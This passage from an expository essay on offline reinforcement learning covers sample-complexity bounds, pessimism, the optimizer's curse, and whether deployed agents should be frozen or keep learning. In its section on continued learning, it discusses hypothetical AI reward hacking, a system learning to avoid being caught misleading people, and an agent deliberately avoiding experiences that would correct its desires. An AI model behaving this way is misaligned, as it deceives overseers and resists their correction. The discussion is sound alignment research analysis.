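episodes. The best logging policy in this worst case picks its actions uniformly at random.

Their proof uses a combination lock. Suppose a robot must choose correctly between two buttons at each of 20 doors, and a wrong button sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The last correct button gives a reward that averages +1 in one version of the building and −1 in the other. The versions are otherwise identical, so only an episode that gets through all 20 doors helps tell them apart. Random presses succeed about once in $2^{20}$ (roughly a million) episodes. An active learner can remember which buttons failed, so it needs at most 20 failed episodes to find the combination, plus a few successful ones to average out the noise in the reward.

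Logging with a good policy does not help in the worst case. In the discounted version of the lock, the final reward is worth about $2\varepsilon$ from the starting state, so a policy that almost never reaches it is already within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. Reducing that gap to $\varepsilon$ still takes exponentially many episodes.

The lower bound is nearly tight, since Xiao and colleagues showed that a learner can estimate the transition probabilities from random data, plan with those estimates, and need only a polynomial factor more episodes. The number stays manageable if either $S$ or $H$ is small, or if a simulator lets the learner sample any state-action pair directly. With a simulator, on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The number of episodes grows exponentially because a policy chosen in advance has to reach the last door.

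Xiao and colleagues also criticise the benchmarks for offline learning. They write that the promising results almost always come from logs of a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such a policy already does most of the task correctly, and they consider this way of collecting data unrealistic.

### Exact data and a linear value function

Even a learner that can sample any state-action pair may fail if it has to generalise. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2021) gives a passive learner favourable conditions, except that it cannot choose new data in response to what it observes. A helper who knows the class of problems, but not which one the learner faces, chooses the data. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each chosen pair, as if it had seen infinitely many trials. It also knows that the optimal values are a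 weighted sum of $d+1$ known features, so it only has to find the weights.

The passive learner nevertheless needs at least

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{d}}{\big(4\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)\big)^{(d-1)/2}}$$

state-action pairs. With fewer, there is some problem in the class on which it cannot be more than 50% sure of coming within 0.5 of the best return, on a scale where returns run from −1 to 1. For $d$ = 21 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the bound is over ten trillion pairs, while an online learner needs 22. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 it is only about 1,200, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how far ahead the agent must look.

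In Zanette's construction, the agent can take a safe action worth 0.5 or choose a direction, a vector $a$ of length at most 1 with no negative components. The reward for choosing $a$ is $a \cdot w - \gamma$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, where $w$ is a hidden direction of length 1, so only directions almost parallel to $w$ earn a reward. With probability $a \cdot w/\gamma$, capped at 1, the agent can then choose a direction again, and otherwise the episode ends. Choosing $w$ every time is worth 1. A twin problem has the same transitions, but no direction ever gives a reward, so the safe action is best.

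Since exponentially many narrow cones could contain $w$, no log of reasonable size has an action in each. An online learner first tries one direction along each of the $d$ axes, and each trial gives one component of $w$ through the probability that the episode continues. It then tries $w$ and receives either $1-\gamma$ or nothing. An offline learner with the first $d$ trials in its log could also calculate $w$, but it could not try $w$ to find out which it would receive.

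Zanette attributes the difficulty to bootstrapping. A logged transition gives the learner an equation for the value of one state-action pair minus the discounted value of the next pair, and the next pair's term can cancel the feature that the helper chose the first pair to measure. More samples of the same pairs do not help. With exact data and a fixed number of steps $H$, $dH$ pairs would be enough, because the learner could work backwards from the last step, where the reward is the whole value.

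### Coverage

In both constructions the log lacks, or almost lacks, the data that matter. Theorists measure this with a coverage ratio, which they call the concentrability coefficient:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits a state-action pair, and $\mu$ is how often that pair occurs in the log. If the policy takes the service lift in 20% of its steps, but the lift is taken in only 0.1% of logged steps, the ratio $d^{\pi}/\mu$ is at least 200 for some state-action pair.

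Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this ratio matters in small environments. Suppose the policy often visits a pair whose reward is either +1 or −1. The learner cannot evaluate the policy until that pair appears in the log, which takes $1/\mu$ records on average. For the pair with the highest ratio, that number is at least $C^{\pi}$.

Offline learning works if the log covers the best policy, even if it covers few others. Rawat reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that on the order of $SH^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, where $C^*$ is the ratio for the best policy. For discounted problems, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the order of $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, which the best known methods match up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the ratio therefore doubles the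 data required. In the lock with 20 doors, a random log has a $C^*$ of about a million, so learning from it still takes exponentially many samples.

If $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logging policy in the worst case. Improvement is still possible in some problems. For example, if a bandit's log contains a good arm and a bad arm, the learner can choose the good one, although a third arm missing from the log may be better.

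### Pessimism

An offline learner does not know which policy is best, so it cannot check whether the log covers that policy. It can still avoid trusting estimates based on little data. Suppose arm A has averaged 0.7 over 1,000 pulls and arm B 0.9 over two. With the UCB bonus from the previous section, A scores 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82 and B scores 0.9 + 2.63 = 3.53, so an online learner pulls B and learns its value. An offline learner cannot pull B, so it should subtract the bonus instead. A then scores 0.58 and B −1.73, and the learner chooses A.

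*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extended this to problems with many states. Its algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimate at step $h$. The penalty must be large enough that, with high probability, it exceeds the error of every estimate. When it does, each penalised estimate is no higher than the correct target and at most $2\Gamma_h(s,a)$ below it.

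The learned policy can fall short because of overestimates along the path it takes, or because of underestimates along the path of the best policy. The penalty removes the overestimates, which leaves

$$\text{loss} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The sum runs only over what the best policy $\pi^*$ visits, so a bad action with little data adds nothing to it. Jin and colleagues make no assumption about coverage; if the log covers the best policy poorly, the bound is large. They also proved that in problems with a certain linear structure, no algorithm can improve on this bound, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon. They do assume that the log comes from the environment in which the policy will act, so the bound no longer applies if that environment has since changed.

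*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews penalties that depend on how much an action's outcomes vary. A penalty based only on the number of records is larger than necessary for an action whose outcomes hardly vary.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a more general bound for choosing the option with the highest estimate. If $f$ is the true value, $\hat f$ the estimate, $x^*$ the best option and $\hat x$ the one chosen, then

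$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \inf_x\big[f(x^*) - \hat f(x)\big] + \sup_x\big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big].$$

The first term is small if at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, but the second is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Suppose a learner compares 1,000 policies and chooses the one with the highest estimate. If it underestimates 999 of them and rates one good policy correctly, the policy it chooses is at least as good as that one. If it instead rates 999 correctly and gives one poor policy the highest estimate, it chooses the poor policy.

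An online learner that always takes the top-ranked action corrects its overestimates, but its underestimates can last. An offline learner is harmed mainly by its overestimates, because it commits to its choice without trying it. Buckman and colleagues conclude that without pessimism a learner may need a log that is informative about every possible policy. They argue, but do not prove, that real tasks are often close to this worst case, because most policies are bad and there are too few data to evaluate them all.

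Many offline methods penalise any departure from the policy that collected the data, instead of penalising uncertainty. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a cruder form of pessimism, and that a method that uses it may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Where coverage is not enough

A good coverage ratio is enough for a learner that uses a table, but a learner that has to generalise needs more. Jia and colleagues studied estimating how well a given policy would do. They showed that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with $H$ even when the log consists of complete episodes from a single policy, there are two actions, the coverage ratio grows only as $H^3$, and the learner's set of candidate value functions includes the true one. The difficulty arises when two states behave differently but have the same value under every candidate function. In a large world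 the log rarely contains a state twice, so the learner has to treat the two as one state, and the log may cover these merged states far worse than it covers the real ones.

Stronger assumptions can remove this obstacle. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) proves that complete episodes and good coverage are enough if the horizon is fixed and the value function of every policy is linear in known features.

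Earlier work on learners that look for the best policy assumed that the candidate functions include the optimal values, that the log covers only some policies, and that one exact update of any candidate gives another candidate. It proved that these conditions are enough for linear functions. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that they are not enough for function classes in general.

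Coverage also matters when the learner sees only comparisons between whole episodes. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) bounds the learner's error in this setting. The parts of the error that come from limited data shrink as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is a coverage ratio and $n$ is the size of the dataset.

### The loss of a policy that stays fixed

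These theorems bound what an agent can learn from logged data while it is still choosing a policy. They do not cover a frozen agent, which has stopped learning, and that case needs only a short calculation.

Suppose the environment changes, and the frozen policy then earns $\Delta$ less per step, on average, than the best policy for the new conditions. $T$ steps after the change, it has earned $\Delta T$ less than that policy would have.

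Now suppose a learner faces the same change with two routes to choose from, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by $\Delta$ on average. It tries each route $n$ times and then keeps to the one with the higher average. The trials cost $n\Delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from the truth, the chance that it settles on the worse route is at most $e^{-n\Delta^2}$. Its expected loss is therefore at most

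$$n\Delta + T\Delta e^{-n\Delta^2}.$$

If $n = \ln T/\Delta^2$, this comes to $\ln T/\Delta + \Delta$, which grows only with the logarithm of time. With $\Delta$ = 0.2 and $n$ rounded up:

| Steps after the change | Loss of the frozen policy | Upper bound on the learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | about 35 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | about 46 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | about 69 |

This learner needs to know $\Delta$ and $T$ to set $n$. UCB methods need neither, and their loss also grows logarithmically.

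The learner does better than the frozen agent only if the change hurts the frozen policy and lasts, and if the learner can observe its rewards and survive its mistakes. If the old route is still the best, the frozen agent loses nothing, while the learner loses about 46 over 10,000 steps by trying other routes.

Exploration can take far more episodes when there are many states. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) considers a learner that must guess a hidden sequence of $H$ binary choices and sees only whether the whole sequence was right. After $m$ episodes of its own, its expected shortfall from the best return of 1 is still at least $1-(m+1)2^{-H}$ on some sequence. For 20 choices and 100,000 episodes, that is 0.90. Such a learner does hardly better than a frozen agent for a very long time. The lock with 20 doors is easy for an active learner only because it sees immediately when it has pressed a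 wrong button.

Old data can speed up learning after a change, but only if they are still informative about the new conditions. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) proves a lower bound on the loss of a learner that starts with a log of old data and keeps learning in a changed environment. The bound is the smaller of two terms, and the term that depends on the log applies when the log is informative.

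The frozen policy loses $\Delta T$ whether its training overvalued the old route or undervalued the new one. A frozen agent with a memory of the current episode may lose less than $\Delta T$, but if that memory clears between episodes, its total loss still grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

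## The argument that a frozen agent inherits the error

A frozen policy that no longer fits its conditions loses the same amount at every step, whatever caused the poor fit. Overestimation is one possible cause. The argument for this has four premises and draws a parallel with offline learning.

1. An offline learner's overestimates persist because it never visits the situations it overvalues, so no outcome can lower the estimates.
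2. A frozen agent does visit them, but the outcomes do not change its parameters.
3. After release, the agent meets situations that its training data did not cover.
4. In those situations it acts on extrapolated value estimates, and the ones it acts on tend to be too high.
5. The agent therefore goes on making the same mistakes for as long as its parameters stay fixed.

The second premise is true almost by definition, except that an agent with a memory of the current episode can react to a bad outcome until the memory clears. The other premises depend on how closely a frozen agent resembles an offline learner, and the two differ in at least five ways.

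### Errors that grow and errors that stay the same

An offline learner's overestimates can grow during training, because each update passes the upward bias of the maximum on to an earlier state.

With ten equally good actions in every state, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in their estimates, that bias is about 1.54. If all the estimates are also too high by a common amount $e$, the target is too high by $\gamma(e + 1.54)$. With enough training, and if the noise does not average out, $e$ settles where this equals $e$ itself:

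$$e = \frac{1.54\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

That is about 14 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 152 for 0.99.

Freezing stops this process. A frozen network gives the same estimate for a state after a million decisions as after one. But it keeps whatever errors built up during training, so an agent trained offline and then frozen may be deployed with badly inflated estimates.

If offline learning does badly mainly because errors grow during training, an offline learner should get worse the longer it trains on the same data, while a frozen agent in unchanged conditions should keep performing at the same level. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports roughly this result from an experiment in which a copy of a frozen game-playing agent kept training on data generated by the original. The comparison with offline learning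 therefore supports the claim that a frozen agent's errors persist, but gives no reason to expect them to grow.

### Unseen actions and unseen states

When an offline learner computes a target, the starting state and the next state both come from the log, so only the next action can be missing from it. The usual remedies for offline error, which forbid or penalise such actions, depend on this.

After release, the robot may encounter a state that is not in the log at all. If the hospital opens a new wing, the log contains no actions for its corridors. A rule that restricts the robot to logged actions then leaves it nothing to choose from, although the network still outputs an estimate for every turn.

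The robot can also reach new states even if the hospital does not change. As Ostrovski and colleagues point out, small errors in a network's output change the agent's behaviour and therefore the states it meets next. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one step out of a thousand in familiar states, and at every step once a mistake has taken it out of them. Over a 100-step episode, it makes about 4.9 mistakes on average. If it could return to familiar states immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.1.

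If unseen states are the main difficulty, a method that avoids unseen actions in training should still do badly in states outside its data, and data that cover more states should help even if the actions in them are worse. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found evidence for both predictions in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*

Researchers trained agents offline on six simulated tasks (two mazes, a kitchen and three tasks for a robot hand), using a method that learns values only from logged actions. They then let the agents act and keep learning, and measured how far the agents' actions were from those of a near-optimal expert. In many of the tasks, further learning reduced this distance only in states the agents visited. The distance often stayed flat in states from the dataset, which suggests that the agents had already learned about as much as they could there.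 The distance in visited states was the best predictor of performance.

In a maze task and a robot-hand task, Park and colleagues also collected data from expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. More noise made the actions worse but covered a wider range of states. The agents generally did better when their training data covered the wider range.

These results support the third premise but weaken the parallel. Offline learners are known for overestimating unseen actions. The method in these tests was built to avoid that, but its agents still failed to act well in unseen states. The distance from an expert's action does not show whether an agent overvalued anything, because an agent can also choose badly in a new state when its estimates are too low.

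### What online training has already corrected

By the time its developers freeze it, an agent trained online, unlike an offline learner, has visited many of the situations it overvalued and lowered its estimates for them. It still has errors in states it never visited, and it still overestimates some actions it gave up.

Past correction does not protect a frozen agent when the world changes, because a change can turn a correct estimate into an overestimate. Suppose developers freeze the two-state agent after its fourth trip, when it correctly stops at $s$, and the reward for stopping then falls from 2 to 0.5. Going is worth 0.9, so it is now better than stopping. The frozen agent still values stopping at 2, so it keeps stopping and loses 0.4 in every episode.

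An agent that kept learning would stop once and lower its estimate for stopping to 1.25. It would then go, because it values going at 1.575, and lower that estimate to 1.2375. It would stop a second time, lower its estimate for stopping to 0.875, and always go after that. Its total loss would be 0.8.

Comparing two frozen agents that perform equally well under training conditions, one trained online and one offline, should show the effect of past correction. In states the online agent visited often, its estimates should match the returns it gets, while the offline agent's estimates may be too high even in states from its log. In states neither agent has seen, the online agent should have no advantage. It could even do worse if it settled into a narrow routine during training, since a log collected from many policies may cover more states.

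### Agents that run without a critic

The fourth premise requires that the agent act on value estimates. A released DQN does, but an actor that runs without its critic does not. How much of the critic's error remains in such an actor's policy depends on how its designers trained it.

Park and colleagues compared several ways of training an actor from the same critic. One method imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly, so the actor stays within the range of the logged actions. Another adjusts the actor towards the actions with the highest estimates while penalising it for moving far from the data. On a simulated walking task with data from exploratory policies, the first actor scored 99 and the second scored 191. Across 16 combinations of task and critic, the second method did as well or better in 15. Two actors can therefore inherit very different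 things from one critic, and in these tests it helped to let the actor follow the critic some way beyond the data.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a frozen critic is of use after training. At each step of an evaluation run, they moved the actor's chosen action a little in the direction that raised the critic's estimate:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. In a second version, the actor continued training on the states it visited, with the critic still frozen. Both versions beat the unadjusted actor on many of the eight tasks.

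If frozen value estimates were mostly misleading in unfamiliar states, following them more closely should have lowered the scores. The scores did not fall, which is evidence against a simple form of the argument in which the critic's estimates are the main thing that goes wrong. This evidence is limited because the tasks did not change, so the agents met unfamiliar states only when their own behaviour took them away from the data.

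The version that kept training the actor also shows that an agent can update its parameters without correcting its overestimates. The actor learned from new states but not from new rewards. Where the critic's estimates were too high, further training would only have fitted the actor more closely to the error.

A policy trained purely by imitation is a useful comparison because it never had a critic. If it fails in new conditions as often as an actor trained with a critic, poor generalisation is enough to explain the failures. If the actor fails more often, and does so by pursuing things that brought reward in training, overvaluation becomes a better explanation. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation look for this type of failure.

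### The optimizer's curse

An extrapolated estimate can be too low as easily as too high, so the claim that an agent acts on overestimates needs a reason. One reason comes from decision theory and does not involve learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

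Suppose there are several options with true values $\mu_i$ and estimates $V_i$, each of which is correct on average. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The estimation errors don't affect which option is $j$, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

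The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. If all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimates are as follows.

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, reports that choosing the highest estimate among 30 equally good options overstates its value by about 2 standard deviations of the estimation error, on average. For ten options the figure is 1.54, the same one that drives up the targets in offline training. Offline training feeds this error back into the estimates repeatedly, whereas a frozen agent's error arises from a single choice. A frozen agent that faces ten unfamiliar actions will therefore tend to overvalue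 the one it takes, even if training left its estimates unbiased.

Overestimation is worst when all the options have equal true values. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually also has the highest estimate, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler worked out an example with three options whose true values are $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. A simulation error made their published overestimates too small, and they replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

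| Gap $\Delta$ | Average overestimate, 2006 | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

An agent can greatly overestimate what it will get and still choose as well as possible. When the gap is 0, the overestimate is at its largest, but the chooser loses nothing because all three options are equally good. When the gap is 1, the chooser misses the best option 27% of the time and loses 1 or 2 with each miss, so the expected loss is at least 0.27.

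Correlated errors also reduce the overestimate. Suppose two options have the same true value and each estimate is either too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the option with the higher estimate is overestimated by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always equal, the average overestimate is 0. A neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. With ten options, a correlation of 0.75 between every pair of errors would reduce the average overestimate from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.77.

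As a remedy, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about how good options of that type usually are. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior. Suppose option values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A familiar option with an estimate of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.1 stays at about 0.79. An unfamiliar option with an estimate of 1.5 and a standard error of 2 drops to 1.5 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.3, so the chooser should take the familiar one.

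Readers of the online essay argued about how much this helps. One pointed out that it usually leaves the choice unchanged and only lowers the expected result, which is true when all the estimates are equally reliable. Another gave an example in which it changes the choice. Ten boxes of gold coins are labeled with the approximate number inside. The first label, 50, is exact. The other nine can be wrong by up to 19 either way, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so a person who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

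Several readers also asked where the prior should come from, and Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty. This is a practical obstacle for a frozen agent, because an ordinary value network outputs a value estimate with no indication of its reliability. The agent would need a separate measure of how unfamiliar its situation is.

Pessimism needs no prior, but it improves the choice only if it lowers the less reliable estimates more, as the penalties in the previous section do. If a designer lowers all ten estimates by the same two standard deviations, the ranking doesn't change, and the chosen option's estimate is on average 0.46 too low instead of 1.54 too high.

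### One visit or many

The optimizer's curse affects an online learner's first choice as much as a frozen agent's. Both act on the same estimates and get the same result. In the two-state example, the gap between the two came entirely from later trips.

A fair test of the conclusion should therefore compare frozen and learning agents on repeated encounters with the same situation. Their results should be equal on the first encounter, and the gap should widen with each later one. A test in which every situation occurs only once cannot show the disadvantage of freezing, unless the learner can apply what it learns in one situation to others.

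How often a frozen agent repeats an error also depends on the error itself. An agent that can choose where to go keeps entering the states it overvalues and avoiding those it undervalues, so its mistakes mostly come from overestimates. If the situation is imposed on it, as when builders close a corridor, how often the error recurs depends on how often the corridor closes.

Counting mistakes is more complicated when an agent has many copies. If a thousand hospitals each run a robot with the same parameters, and each robot encounters a new type of jammed lift once, the manufacturer sees the same mistake a thousand times. Learning in each robot separately would not prevent any of these mistakes, because each robot would learn only after its own encounter. The manufacturer could prevent most of them by pooling the results and updating every robot.

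### Whether a deployed agent should go on learning

If freezing preserves errors, continued learning might correct them, depending on what the updates move the value estimates towards. Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that both too little and too much updating are dangerous.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, writes about a hypothetical future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns somewhat as he thinks the brain does, with an actor, a critic and a model of the world. One of its two learning processes would learn how the world works and find plans. The other would update the system's "desires", his term for what the value function rates as good, so that they predict reward more and more accurately.

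If the system updates too little, its desires may be wrong for new situations, which he identifies with goal misgeneralisation. If it updates too much, its desires fit the reward function so closely that they include the function's mistakes, which is specification gaming, or reward hacking. For example, if a person's approval brings reward, the system may learn to force people to approve.

Self-correction moves estimates towards the expected return under the reward function as written, so it removes one type of overestimate but can create another. Suppose the hospital robot gets its +10 when a sensor at the ward door detects a package. An online robot may discover that an empty box sets off the sensor and earns the same reward in fewer steps. It then raises its estimate for carrying empty boxes, which is accurate under the reward function but far too high for the hospital's purposes. A robot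 frozen before this discovery would still deliver medicine.

Byrnes thinks it is too crude to let a system's desires update for a while and then simply switch the updating off while the system goes on learning about the world. This would work if training taught the intended desire first and the flawed one later, but he sees no reason to expect that order. A system might learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's reactions when they catch it are the more direct signal. Freezing the desires at any point could then preserve the wrong one.

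He puts more hope in preventing some updates and allowing others. For example, he suggests that people learn compassion mostly from others who are physically present, and do not unlearn it when those others are absent. He does not claim to have a solution, and describes the choice between the two perils as "pick your poison".

Two of Byrnes's cases show that a system that can still update does not always correct itself. The first is a fear of spiders that can survive thousands of harmless encounters. He explains this as a loop in which the predicted fear triggers the bodily reaction, which then confirms the prediction. The second is a person who never smokes, to avoid becoming addicted. A sufficiently capable agent might likewise avoid situations that would change its desires. Unlike an ordinary learner that misses good options by accident, this agent would avoid the corrective experience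 on purpose.

On under-updating, one reader replied to Byrnes that language models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from text, so desires fixed at some point might extend to new situations better than he expects. Byrnes partly anticipates this in a note, where he writes that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a language model that judges a strange scenario well has not necessarily left its training distribution. The two sides disagree here about how much the training data cover, which is hard to settle by argument.

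In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues for continued training in settings where no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that actually arise, without having to anticipate the difficult ones. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on new data restores its performance, and by assumption its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

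His formal version uses three quantities. $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, and $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions, between collecting data and using a system trained on them. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always decides as intended, within the order of

$$\rho\,k\sqrt{T}.$$

If each decision is valued on the assumption that all later ones will be good, the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls of the individual decisions. Standard results for online learning then give the $\sqrt{T}$.

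For example, with constant factors ignored and $\rho$ = $k$ = 1, the retrained system's shortfall over 10,000 decisions is about 100, compared with 2,000 for a frozen policy that loses 0.2 per decision. A delay of 30 decisions raises the shortfall to 3,000, more than the frozen policy loses, and the retrained system does not outperform the frozen policy until about 22,500 decisions. If a single decision can lose 10,000, the bound for $k$ = 1 rises to a million and is useless.

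Christiano acknowledges that the standard results behind the guarantee hold for convex problems, in which every local minimum of the training error is also a global one, and that training a neural network is not a convex problem. He expects something similar to hold for networks in practice, and thinks the experiments he knows of are consistent with this.

He also assumes at first that the training signal is an unbiased estimate of each decision's long-run value, and admits that nobody could compute the exact value. This matters for self-correction because an agent without such a signal usually bootstraps, with the failures that Kumar and colleagues found.

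Christiano and Byrnes disagree less than they first appear to. Christiano treats finding a good training objective as the problem that remains once the stakes are low, and he does not claim to have solved it. He warns that a world of low-stakes decisions could still deteriorate through many small steps that people do not understand. Byrnes's objection to continued updating applies when the reward function is flawed. They differ mainly in what they want to work on. Christiano sets aside irreversible decisions to study the objective, while Byrnes expects any reward function people can write down to have exploitable edge cases.

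One reviewer of Christiano's post likes its simplification but notes that it removes the problem of a system learning the wrong goal from a good objective, which some researchers consider central. Another thinks that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes version, and that the remaining danger lies in systems that could change the world abruptly and irreversibly. If so, continued learning gives the least protection in the situations that worry people most, because it would correct the system only after the disaster.

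### The case for freezing

The main practical argument for freezing is that developers can test a fixed system before anyone relies on it, and the results still apply to the system people use. Suppose testers draw 3,000 cases at random from the situations in which the system will work, and it fails in none of them. They can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time. If the system keeps learning, this holds only for the version they tested. The first update could make it better or worse, and later updates from user traffic could add new errors.

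Testing can also replace some of the missing feedback. In a simulator, testers can put the agent into situations it rates highly and compare its estimates with the returns it gets. If they find an overestimate, they can go back to training before release. Bad outcomes like the two-state agent's four bad trips then happen in the simulator, where they do little harm.

The statistical guarantee does not cover situations missing from the tests. If 1% of the cases after release are of a type the testers never sampled, the system could fail in all of them, and its overall failure rate could be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. The test set thus has the same coverage problem as the training log. Christiano's contrast applies here, because the developers of a frozen system have to think of the difficult decisions in advance, while those who keep training do not.

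Park and colleagues' results with noisier data suggest that training on broader data before release reduces the problem without any learning afterwards. When conditions do not change, freezing an agent that already has the right policy also avoids losing reward to exploration.

Developers can retrain an agent on new data, test it and release it as a new frozen version. The testing time becomes part of the delay $k$ in Christiano's formula. If a service makes 1,000 decisions a day, a month of testing adds 30,000 decisions to the delay, and every overestimate in the released version stays in use for at least a month. Shorter tests would reduce the delay but give weaker evidence about each new version.

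## Experiments in which two agents share data and only one acts

The argument about frozen agents depends on the assumption that an agent needs the results of its own actions to correct its overestimates. Comparing an ordinary online learner with an ordinary offline one is a poor test of this assumption, because the two usually also differ in the amount, quality and order of their training data. Researchers have instead trained agents in pairs. In each pair, an active agent acts and learns as usual, while a passive agent with the same algorithm and kind of network learns from the data the active agent collects. The passive agent acts only when the researchers measure its score, and it does not train on the results.

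If the passive agent does worse, the data were still good enough to learn from, because the active agent learned from them. But the data include the outcomes of the active agent's mistakes and may not include the outcomes of the different mistakes the passive agent makes.

The two agents must start from different random parameters. If they started with the same parameters and trained on the same data in the same order, they would stay essentially identical and make the same mistakes. The design therefore measures how well the data that correct one agent's errors can train another agent whose errors are different.

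### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. They trained agents with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, on three datasets without letting the agents act.

- *Final buffer.* An agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and the researchers kept every transition. The noise was meant to give broad coverage.
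- *Concurrent.* An active agent trained with lighter noise while a passive agent learned alongside it from the same buffer.
- *Imitation.* A fully trained agent supplied a million transitions as an expert.

In all three cases, the agents that learned without acting did much worse than the agents that collected the data. In the concurrent test, the gap appeared in every trial. The active agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the passive agent's diverged. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference between the two agents' initial policies was enough to cause this.

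The expert data did not help either. The agent soon moved from the expert's actions to others with higher extrapolated values, its estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. An expert rarely takes bad actions, so its log contains little information about their consequences.

The same researchers also showed that an agent can learn without acting. Their algorithm, BCQ, mostly restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the data. It matched or outperformed the data-collecting agent in every task, with stable value estimates. Ordinary DDPG also learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 steps of random actions, which were enough to cover such small tasks. Passive learning failed when the data left many actions untried and the algorithm could still select them.

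### The tandem effect in Atari games

Ostrovski and colleagues developed the concurrent test into a general method called tandem reinforcement learning, in which two agents learn from the same data but only one chooses the actions. They modelled it on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision.

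The two agents used Double DQN and trained on the same batches in the same order. The active agent took a million steps in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers measured both agents' scores after every round. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. The researchers found the same "tandem effect" in small control problems, in simplified versions of Atari games, and with R2D2, a more complex agent with a memory.

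The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent preferred, but their values for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, the agents' top-ranked actions differed in more than 75% of states, averaged over the games. Two agents that picked at random among four actions would disagree about as often. Not all of these disagreements lower the score, because in many states the choice of action hardly matters.

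In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. That is too few games for large overestimates to fully explain the passive network's poor performance, so Ostrovski and colleagues separately tested three possible causes: bootstrapping, gaps in the data, and the way the network generalises.

### Shared targets

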